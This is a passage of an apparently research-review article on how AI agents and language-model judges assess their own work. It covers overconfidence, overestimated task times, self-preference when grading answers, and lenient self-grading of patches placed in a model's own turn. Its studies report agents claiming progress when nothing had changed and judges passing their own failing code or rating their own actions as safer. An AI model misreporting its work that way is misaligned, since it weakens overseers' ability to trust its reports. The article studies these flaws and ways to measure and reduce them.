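In *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), eight multimodal models (models that take images as well as text) controlled a simulated agent doing household tasks. The researchers made some actions fail and undid some of the agent's progress, so that it couldn't assume its plan had worked. The agent's own forecasts of the outcome became more accurate as the work went on, so doing the work doesn't always make an agent more overconfident. But its estimates of how much it had *already* achieved became more inflated in the later stages, and it often reported progress when nothing had changed.

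*Last Step Matters* (2026) compared agents' confidence at the final step with their average confidence over the first 70% of the run. Final confidence was 15 points higher than the earlier average in runs that ended correctly and 6 points lower in runs that didn't, and the two groups diverged in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The paper's explanation is that agents keep switching between approaches, so their early confidence concerns an approach they may soon drop. This would explain why the mid-run doubts in Kaddour and colleagues' study were so uninformative. It also fits Barkan and colleagues' finding that several Sonnet models improved their AUROC significantly when they looked back at their submitted work.

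None of this shows that agents can tell when an attempt is failing. Neither of the two main studies applied Hathidara's stricter test, which compares attempts at the same task.

### Newer models and other kinds of work

The models in the two main studies are now at least about a year old. More recent results show smaller gaps in some cases, but on different tasks.

*Blind Spots* (2026) asked three models to predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. All three were overconfident on both sets.

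| Overconfidence before the work | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

The comparison covers one large model, GLM-5.2, and two small ones. All three lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

Overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the tasks are, so GLM-5.2's 13-point gap doesn't show that newer agents have mostly overcome the problem. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can overestimate its success rate by at most 10 points, while one that succeeds 22% of the time can overestimate it by up to 78. The effect goes beyond arithmetic. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that language models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones, as people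 tend to be. The gaps of 34 to 55 points on SWE-bench Pro come from work that agents usually fail, so we shouldn't expect gaps that large on routine jobs.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents predicted their own scores on long, specialised tasks. Their predictions were too high on average, but were more accurate when the agents had more information about the task.

Forecasts can also be far off as probabilities and still be useful. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 mathematical conjectures and forecast its chance of solving each one. Some had already been resolved, and the final analysis covered 87. The forecasts were useful for ranking the conjectures but badly wrong as success rates, much like agent B's in the earlier example. The model kept only conjectures it gave at least a 50% chance of solving,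 so the experiment can't show whether its forecasts below 50% were any better.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports better discrimination between success and failure after the work than Kaddour and colleagues found. Four models stated their confidence in finished runs on SWE-bench Verified, with AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.83. Their calibration varied much more, with an expected calibration error of 0.11 for the best model and 0.50 for the worst. The models judged the run as well as the resulting patch, which may have helped, and the tasks were easier than those in SWE-bench Pro. On AppWorld, another set of agent tasks, a failed run can show no obvious sign of failure, and the average AUROC was 0.72.

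*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that a model's forecasts may not draw on any special knowledge of itself. It asked models to predict their own behaviour on four kinds of short test, including one of capability. Frontier models' predictions were just as accurate when the question no longer mentioned the model itself, and they matched smaller models' behaviour about as well as the frontier models' own. The predictions seemed to reflect how AI assistants behave in general. If forecasts of success on long tasks work the same way, an agent's forecast of its own success is closer to an estimate of how hard the task is for AIs in general than to a report on its own abilities. That would also make it less surprising that more capable models aren't always better at forecasting.

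### How long will the work take?

AI agents mostly show the reverse of the planning fallacy, because they expect their work to take longer than it does.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as writing code or summarising a text. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) did the same with three newer agents and 222 longer tasks, and timed the agents in separate runs with no time limit.

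| Model | Tasks | Typical estimate ÷ actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Short | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o | Short | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Short | 0.78 |
| OLMo3-7B | Short | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Long | about 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Long | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Long | 1.3 |

A figure above 1 means that the model's time estimate was too high. The figures for short tasks are medians, and those for long tasks are geometric means, which are averages suited to ratios. Only the two small open models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo3-7B, typically gave estimates that were too low. On the long tasks, 83% of GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were too high, as were 66% of GPT-6 Astra's and 63% of Fable 5.1's.

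A likely reason is that models learn from text about how long work takes people. That text doesn't include how fast the model itself runs, which depends on the hardware and on how busy the servers are. Models do partly allow for being faster than people. In a preliminary test, Fable 5's time estimates for a skilled professional were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were about three times as long. This correction was still much too small, at least for Sol.

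Garikaparthi also tested whether models could predict which of two tasks would take them longer. In 11 of the pairs, the task that looked harder was quicker. GPT-5 chose correctly in only two of these, which suggests that it was judging by apparent difficulty. The sample is small, and some of the pairs differed by less than a second.

The newer agents' smaller errors may be partly due to the longer tasks. GPT-5's median ratio fell from 7.8 to 3.8 when Garikaparthi raised its reasoning effort from minimal to high, largely because it took longer, which brought its actual times closer to its overestimates. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe a similar coincidence in an early study, where Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not tell long programming tasks from short ones and predicted roughly an hour and a half for nearly all of them. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so it looked well calibrated,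 while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes and looked badly wrong.

Agents estimate a run's duration better after it finishes than before it starts if the record shows how long it took. With the full record, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of only 1.07. That accuracy depended on timestamps and other clues, and when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed them, the model's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were off by a factor of about 2.6 without the clues. GPT-4o, also without timing information, made some extreme errors in Garikaparthi's study, such as claiming that tasks had taken 30 seconds when they had run for ten minutes.

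These results weaken the argument that agents give the most flattering answer to any question about their work. Agents could still be biased when they forecast success, though, because an agent trying to fix a bug may not be trying to fix it quickly.

### People and chatbots on the same questions

Barkan and colleagues had no human comparison for their coding tasks, because paying people to do hundreds of them would have cost too much. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), giving people and chatbots the same questions in five studies. The chatbots weren't working as agents, and the newest dates from early 2025.

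In one study, 164 people and two chatbots tried to identify 20 rough drawings, as in Pictionary. In another, 110 people and four chatbots answered 22 trivia questions by saying whether a number was above or below a given value. In both studies, the people and chatbots predicted their scores after a short practice round and estimated them again at the end.

| | Correct | Predicted before | Estimated after |
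|---|---|---|---|
| **Drawings (out of 20)** | | | |
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| **Trivia (out of 22)** | | | |
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

Before the drawing game, people and ChatGPT-4 were about equally overconfident. After it, people's estimates of their scores were slightly more accurate, while ChatGPT-4's were much less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Flash identified fewer than one drawing in 20 but afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.

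In Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research, Cash says that people lowered their estimates after a task, whereas the chatbots "tended, if anything, to get more overconfident". That is true of the drawing game, but the trivia results are more mixed. Claude Haiku 3.5 became less overconfident after answering, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 underestimated its score both before and after. People predicted their trivia scores accurately but then overcorrected, estimating afterwards that they had got fewer than the 11 correct answers that guessing would give.

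The chatbots were not always overconfident in other tests either. ChatGPT-3.5 predicted the winners of American football games for nine weeks. It estimated that it would get 67% right, and it got 66%. But in a final set of 30 questions about an unnamed university, which nobody could look up, ChatGPT-4o answered 16.3 correctly and estimated 22.9. People answered 15.5 correctly and estimated 16.7.

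People weren't clearly better than the models at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. For the drawings, AUROC, a measure of this ability, was 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT-4 and 0.74 for Gemini. For the trivia, it was 0.50 for people, which is no better than chance, and 0.65 for Sonnet 3.5.

Cash and colleagues also checked which items caused the overconfidence. In the drawing game, people and ChatGPT-4 were most overconfident on largely the same words, with a correlation of 0.91. On the trivia, people's overconfidence did not correlate significantly with any chatbot's, though most of the chatbots tended to be overconfident on the same questions as each other. At least for the drawings, then, much of the variation in overconfidence seems to depend on the word, for both people and machines.

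## Do language models rate their own output too highly?

Running the tests shows whether a forecast about a software repair was right, but no test can settle whether a summary is clear or medical advice is complete. Paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model, called a judge, do the grading. A judge can score one answer at a time, say from 0 to 10, or choose the better of two answers to the same question. Developers use these verdicts to rank models and to train new ones, so a judge that favours its own output could distort both the rankings and the training.

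A judge's own answers may really be better than other models', so measuring its bias means accounting for quality. Suppose a judge gives its own answer 8 and a rival's 6, while trusted graders give them 7.5 and 6. Quality explains 1.5 points of the judge's 2-point gap, and the other 0.5 is self-preference bias. If the trusted graders had given 7.5 and 5.5, their gap would also have been 2 points. The judge would then be lenient, because it scored both answers half a point too high, but it would show no self-preference.

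### Subtracting a trusted grade

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns this subtraction into a measure called the DBG score, the difference between the biased judge's results and those of a "gold" judge that researchers trust. The paper uses choices between two answers instead of grades. A model and a rival answer the same questions, and the model picks the better answer in each pair. Its win rate is the share of pairs in which its own answer wins.

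DBG score = model's win rate according to itself − model's win rate according to the gold judge

A positive score indicates self-preference. Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its place in the pair, so Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers. It preferred them to Llama-3.1-70B's answers 52.3% of the time, while the gold judge preferred them 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's DBG score was −2.2 points. Llama, judging the same pairs, preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so comparing only the two models' judgments would have suggested that Qwen slightly favored itself.

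The scores varied greatly with model size. Against the same rival, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while one with 14 billion scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased.

Their analysis treats a judge's chance of choosing its own answer as σ(δ + b). Here δ is how much better its answer is, b is its bias, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would choose the answer with probability σ(δ), so:

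DBG score = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

The same bias has a larger effect when the two answers are close in quality. With b = 0.5, a judge that should pick its own answer 50% of the time picks it 62% of the time, a difference of 12 points. If its answer should win 95% of the time, the same bias adds less than 2 points. We therefore can't directly compare DBG scores measured against different rivals. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had a DBG score of only 0.6 points, but the gold judge gave it a win rate of 92.4%, which left little room for its own rating to be higher.

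### How reliable is the trusted grade?

Chen and colleagues' gold judge was a panel of three language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3), none from the same family as the main models under test. To check the panel, the researchers had people compare 100 pairs of answers from a large and a small Llama model. The panel gave the large model a win rate of 66%, close to the 63% that people gave it, but they chose the same winner in only 74 of the 100 pairs. Most of the disagreements cancelled out in the total. They might not cancel if the panel and the judge under test shared a bias, such as a preference for long answers. Even the 3-point error in the total is larger than the DBG scores of several large models, so we can't tell from those scores whether the models favour themselves.

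*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour their own answers over others that are about equally good. Two strong models scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25. More capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased.

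This method still depends on the two scoring models, which differed by an average of 0.54 points when they scored the same answer, more than twice the difference the researchers treated as negligible. On a deliberately difficult sample, human experts agreed with 79.8% of the method's decisions about whether two answers were equally good.

### Biased judges and poor judges

A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will choose its own about half the time. If its answers deserve to win only 10% of comparisons, guessing at random gives it a DBG score of 40 points, even though it has no preference for itself. Random guessing could therefore explain the smallest Qwen model's 41.7 points.

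Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this problem. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own answer anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer that had also lost to the rival's, and measured how likely the judge was to choose that one. They counted only the difference between the two likelihoods as self-preference. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5 models, using the general questions and answers that Chen and colleagues had released.

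| Parameters (billions) | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over choosing another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest models chose the worse answer about half the time, whoever had written it. The larger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to make them in their own favour. This reverses the earlier conclusion about size.

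Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to the methods of four earlier papers, covering 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the self-preference that those methods measured exceeded the control, but the excess varied widely between models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points, while the excess for some smaller models was negative. The control is imperfect because two answers can both lose to a rival and still differ in quality. But the models that supplied the replacement answers had win rates close to the judge's own, so large differences in quality were probably uncommon.

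The other 89.6% still matters to someone who asks a model to check its own work. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to detect the error, and so approve its answer even if it doesn't favour its own output. The remedy in that case is a more capable judge, not just a different one.

### Measurements across models

Current models also rank their own answers higher than other models rank them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that US physicians had asked in their work. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one. The researchers compared the rank and score each model gave its own answer with the averages from the other seven models.

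| Model | Average rank from all judges (1 is best) | Places higher in its own ranking | Difference in its own score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
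| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Poor judging can't easily explain this. Random errors would push the best answers down the ranking, but the models that wrote those answers also ranked them higher than the other judges did.

GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher. This can happen when a judge scores every answer harshly. A judge's low scores for its own answers are therefore weak evidence that it underrates them, unless we know how strictly it scores other answers.

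Each of the other seven judges also favours its own answers, so their rankings aren't a neutral reference. When a judge moves its own answer up by d places, the other seven answers fall by an average of d/7. If every judge does this, the measured gap is d + d/7, so a gap of 1.22 places corresponds to a real shift of about 1.07. A more serious limitation is that physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers, because a model may sometimes be right about a merit in its answer that the other judges miss.

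Computer code allows a firmer check, because running it shows which answers are wrong. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 language models to judge whether pieces of code would pass particular tests. For each model, they measured how often it said that failing code would pass, then divided the rate for its own code by the rate for code from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but close to 1 for several others.

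GPT-5 judged 97% of all tests correctly, so its ratio compares two small error rates. A judge that wrongly passed 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own would have the same ratio. GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot than a weaker model's. But when Pombal and colleagues compared code that was about equally hard to judge, the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty groups and was zero in the easiest group.

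The bias was weaker on other tasks. When judges checked whether answers followed simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. On medical conversations, where a majority vote of five judges served as the reference, GPT-5's ratio was 1.54 and it gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100. Two Llama models had ratios of 0.71 and 0.80, so they were harder on their own answers than on other models'.

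Other researchers have found judges that underrate themselves. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) converted judges' choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than other judges did on average, while GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher. The Elo scale's arbitrary starting point affects the size of these percentages, but not whether a model rated itself higher or lower than others did. In Mahbub and Feng (2025), *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, five models answered questions about long texts and then judged pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of the pairs that included it, but that answer was right in only 66%. The weaker models chose their own answers less often than those answers were right.

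Models that judge image captions show the bias too. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 multimodal models caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions. After the researchers adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's captions were, all 12 models favoured their own. The strongest bias was 3.02 standard deviations above the average judge's score. The highest possible value with 12 judges is about 3.3. This measure shows how unusual a judge's scores for its own captions are, but not how many points the bias adds.

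### Models from the same family

A judge can also favour other models from the same developer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of open models, with no model judging its own answers. The Yi judge chose Yi answers 49.7% of the time, while judges from the other three families chose the same answers 42.1% of the time. The Yi judge therefore favoured its own family by about 7.6 points, even though it chose Yi answers only about half the time. All four families showed this bias, which ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

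The simpler method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, mostly measured which family was best. Its results correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the families' answers. It made Qwen, the strongest family, look very biased and Yi, the weakest, look almost unbiased.

Adjusting for human verdicts didn't reduce the bias, though this check was weak because the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. Swapping the order of two answers changed the judges' choice of winner in 55% of pairs, so the researchers averaged the results from both orders.

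In the coding tests, GPT-5 wrongly passed failures by GPT-oss-120B at about 12 times the rate for unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B was more lenient towards GPT-5's code (a ratio of 9.0) than towards its own (6.0), which may be because the stronger model's mistakes were harder to see. But if family bias is often as large as self-preference, a judge may be responding to features that related models share rather than to its own authorship.

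### Why might a judge prefer its own text?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models favour their own text because they recognise it. In their experiments with news summaries, models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Roytburg and colleagues repeated these experiments with their control and found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior summaries. The experiments therefore no longer provide good evidence that recognition causes self-preference.

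Later studies found the same link on other tasks. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models which code they had written. The models' leniency ratio was 1.88 for code they correctly recognised as theirs and 0.72 for code they didn't. Mahbub and Feng found a correlation of 0.63 between a judge claiming a wrong answer as its own and choosing it as the better one. Neither result shows that recognition comes first, since a model might claim an answer as its own because it looks good.

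Mahbub and Feng therefore replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, a change that people said did not affect its quality. The judges were then less likely to recognise their own answers, and less likely to choose them when they were wrong. The same replacements had much less effect when a judge compared two other models' answers, so a loss of quality can't explain most of the change.

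Mahbub and Feng removed the differences in style by having each judge rewrite the rival's answer in the judge's own style. Self-preference rose, though it should have fallen further if style were the only cue. The judges apparently chose the answer they agreed with. A model that has misunderstood a passage will usually agree with its own misunderstanding, even when the author is hidden.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed another explanation in 2024, that judges give higher ratings to text that is more predictable to them. According to Ansari and colleagues' description of the study, judges rated predictable answers more highly than people did. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so it could favour that text without recognising it as its own.

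Awuni and colleagues tested this on model families. On average, judges gave each word or word fragment about twice as high a probability when the answer came from their own family as when it came from another. Adjusting for predictability reduced the statistical link between family and preference by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability caused 61% of the bias, since related models may also make similar arguments and mistakes. Pombal and colleagues found that a bias remained even among the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge, with a ratio of 1.48 on code but only 1.03 on medical conversations.

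Related models may favour one another because they share training. Koyama and colleagues suggest that some multimodal models do so because they reuse components and training data. Chen and colleagues found that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both, perhaps because it made their answers and standards more alike. The last stage of training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, doesn't seem to be the main source of the bias. In one comparison, the raw version of Llama-3.1-8B had a DBG score of 25.6 points and the assistant version had 0.2, although some of the raw model's score may reflect poor judging rather than bias.

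### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) reported an experiment that removed writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences, and did this 30 times. The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. A judge had no prose of its own to recognise, but its choices were still distinctive. A simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

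Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. The remaining difference was 0.003 points.

The researchers next labelled each selection as either "your own selection" or "another language model", whether or not this was true. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Who had actually made the selection had no significant effect on the score. Compared with their scores for unlabelled selections, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only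 lowered scores for those labelled as another model's.

The effect was smaller when the same judges assessed research proposals on a 10-point scale. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1.

In Ansari and colleagues' study, showing judges the real name of the model that had written each answer had the opposite effect, slightly reducing their self-preference from 1.24 places to 1.15. A judge may not connect the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself, whereas the label "your own" is unambiguous. Names also carry reputations. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the label "Claude" raised scores from judges made by three different companies. A developer can also indicate authorship without a label by placing the work in the judge's own earlier turn of the conversation, which Khullar and colleagues tested separately.

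### Changing the text or the judging

Hiding model names won't remove the bias, because most of it was present even when the judges in Ansari and colleagues' study couldn't see the names. Removing phrases such as "your own answer" should help more and is easy to do.

Replacing a few words also takes little compute, though a second model has to choose the synonyms and the judge no longer grades exactly what the first model wrote. Chen and colleagues instead had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in full in the same lively style, which lowered the DBG score of one Llama model from 18.7 points to 7.2 and of a larger one from 3.3 to 1.4. This adds a model call for every answer and erases any real difference in how well the answers were written. In Mahbub and Feng's procedure, by contrast, the judge rewrote only its rival's answer, and the bias grew.

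Detailed grading criteria have had mixed results in reducing self-preference. Ansari and colleagues' judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places too high when they had five criteria to score, and 1.26 without them. Pombal and colleagues found that yes-or-no criteria produced less self-preference than asking a judge to choose between two answers, but not clearly less than asking for a single score. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, and report that this reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. Their method requires only a different prompt, though each judgment takes more work.

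Asking judges to reason before they decide doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that doing so reduced it in some models and increased it in several Qwen models. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort made no clear difference in Pombal and colleagues' tests.

A majority vote of five judges from different families lowered the leniency ratio further. On the coding tests, it cut the ratio from 20 to 4.2 for GPT-5's code, and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But a panel of five needs five judgments for every answer, and it can't correct a mistake that most of its members make. Pombal and colleagues found that judges often made the same mistakes. On tests that every model's code had failed, the judges' verdicts agreed more often than chance would predict, so they were wrongly passing some of the same code.

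Zhang and colleagues instead trained a small network to pull each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges. On 100 new questions, the uncorrected judges rated themselves between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges did. The correction narrowed this range to between 15% lower and 4% higher, and raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. But it can make an unusually good judge slightly worse by pulling it towards the others, and it can reinforce a bias that most of the judges share.

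## Does a model judge work more leniently just after doing it?

Developers often ask a coding agent to check a patch in the same conversation where the agent wrote it. The patch then appears as the agent's own earlier reply, so nobody has to tell the agent who wrote it. Khullar and colleagues tested whether this placement alone changes the grade the agent gives the patch.

### The same patch in three conversations

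Khullar and colleagues chose software issues that a weaker model had failed to fix. A model wrote a patch for each issue, and the project's own tests showed whether the patch worked. The model rated the patch's correctness in three settings:

- In the same reply, where the user asks for a patch and a rating together.
- In a later turn, where the patch stands in the conversation as the model's previous reply and the user then asks for a rating.
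- In a fresh conversation, where the user presents the patch as a proposed fix and asks for a rating.

Because the patch is the same each time, its quality and style can't cause any self-attribution bias. A judge that favors its own coding style should rate the patch just as highly when a user pastes it in. The wording of the request varied a little between settings, but several versions of the fresh-conversation prompt gave similar ratings.

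The later-turn setting allows the clearest comparison because the researchers inserted a fixed patch as the model's previous reply. The paper gives two descriptions of the same-reply setting. In one, the model writes and rates the patch in a single response. In the other, the patch comes from a run in which the model wasn't asked for a rating.

### Higher ratings for failed patches

GPT-5 distinguished its working patches from its failed ones almost perfectly in a fresh conversation, but less well in the other two settings.

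| Where the patch appeared | AUROC, GPT-5 rating its own patches | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 0.99 | – |
| Later turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same reply | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Given 100 pairs of a working and a failed patch, GPT-5 rated the failed patch higher in about one pair when it judged in a fresh conversation, and in about 11 when it judged in the same reply as the patch. Judging in the same reply raised ratings mostly for failed patches, so a developer couldn't correct the ratings by subtracting a fixed amount from all of them.

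Claude Sonnet 4 didn't show this bias with GPT-5's patches, even when they were presented as its own replies. Across the ten models in the study, the bias was strongest when a model rated work it had just generated. A developer who tests a self-grading agent on another model's patches could therefore miss the bias and set a pass mark that lets through too many of the agent's own failures.

The models also tended to rate their actions as safer when the actions appeared in their own turns, sometimes by a wide margin. But when ten models rated essays they hadn't written, presenting an essay as the model's own made the average rating more favourable for three models and less favourable for seven.

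The fresh-conversation AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high. The models that reviewed finished patches for Kaddour and colleagues did little better than chance. Those tasks were harder, but that may not explain such a large difference. A LessWrong reader of a post by Khullar and colleagues noticed that almost all the other models seemed to score GPT-5's patches lower than the smaller GPT-5 Nano's, and asked whether the tasks were too easy or the judges too poor. The experiment is good evidence that a patch's place in the conversation can affect how a model judges it, but the evidence that fresh reviews are nearly perfect is weak.

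### Telling the model who wrote the patch

In a fresh conversation, Khullar and colleagues also told models either that they had written an insecure patch themselves or that another model had. Each model's average ratings in the two cases typically differed by no more than half a point on a 10-point scale. Putting the patch in the model's own turn changed the ratings much more.

This result may be compatible with the experiment by Chae and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict. In that experiment, judges gave work higher scores when it was labelled as their own. For research proposals, the label's effect on overall scores was within the half-point range that Khullar and colleagues found. Story ingredients and research proposals also leave more room for opinion than a patch does.

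A model's stated identity can matter too. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when some models were told they were a different model, their preferences followed the assigned identity rather than their true one.

According to the discussion on LessWrong, models in a fresh conversation were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models'. So in the coding experiments, neither who wrote the patch nor where it appeared in the conversation had much effect on leniency alone. The large increases in leniency came when a model's own patch appeared in its own turn.

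### The self-correction blind spot

A lenient grade matters less if the model still corrects the mistake. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier research, found that self-correction works in tasks with reliable outside feedback. This leaves open whether a model without such feedback can't find its errors or doesn't check for them.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model could then continue. The error was a wrong answer or a faulty solution, and the problems ranged from very simple sums to multi-step mathematics. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, it must have had the knowledge to correct both.

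Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

One Llama model reached the right answer in 55.6% of problems when the error was the user's and 36.3% when it was the model's. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which also suggests that the models could often correct the error but didn't start doing so.

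Tsui had inserted most of these errors, but also tested mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui moved these mistakes into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, in which case presenting the work differently wouldn't help.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came close to replicating the main result with agents. They inserted a wrong claim into an agent's reasoning and asked it to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim in a user's message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in most of them. In ten combinations, the most effective outside source made the agent significantly more likely to say the claim was wrong, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

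Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so the researchers tested how much of the effect came from that added attention. With one Qwen model, repeating the claim inside the agent's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points, which could have been chance. Setting the claim apart with neutral markers raised it by up to 23 points, and presenting it as stored memory raised it by 53 points. Some of the benefit came from making the claim stand out, and some from its apparent source.

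However, final answers hardly improved. Agents often recalculated the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. The researchers had selected problems on which the agents initially failed to point out the error, so the increases don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Does more reasoning help?

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce self-attribution bias. Tsui, by contrast, found that models trained to reason at length corrected their own errors only slightly less often than the user's, or even more often. In a small check by Chen, Su and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 identified every inserted error, whatever its apparent source.

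These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks differ. Tsui measured whether a model could abandon a wrong step and reach the right answer. Reasoning models get a lot of practice at this in training. Grading a finished patch means judging work the model has already submitted, and practice at changing course while solving a problem may not improve that judgement.

### Possible causes

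One possible cause is that models learn to stay consistent with their earlier text. Tsui counted words that often signal a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in data used to train assistants. In five ordinary collections, the median example had none. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Training a Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two reduced its blind spot by 76%, which is good evidence that training data contribute to the problem.

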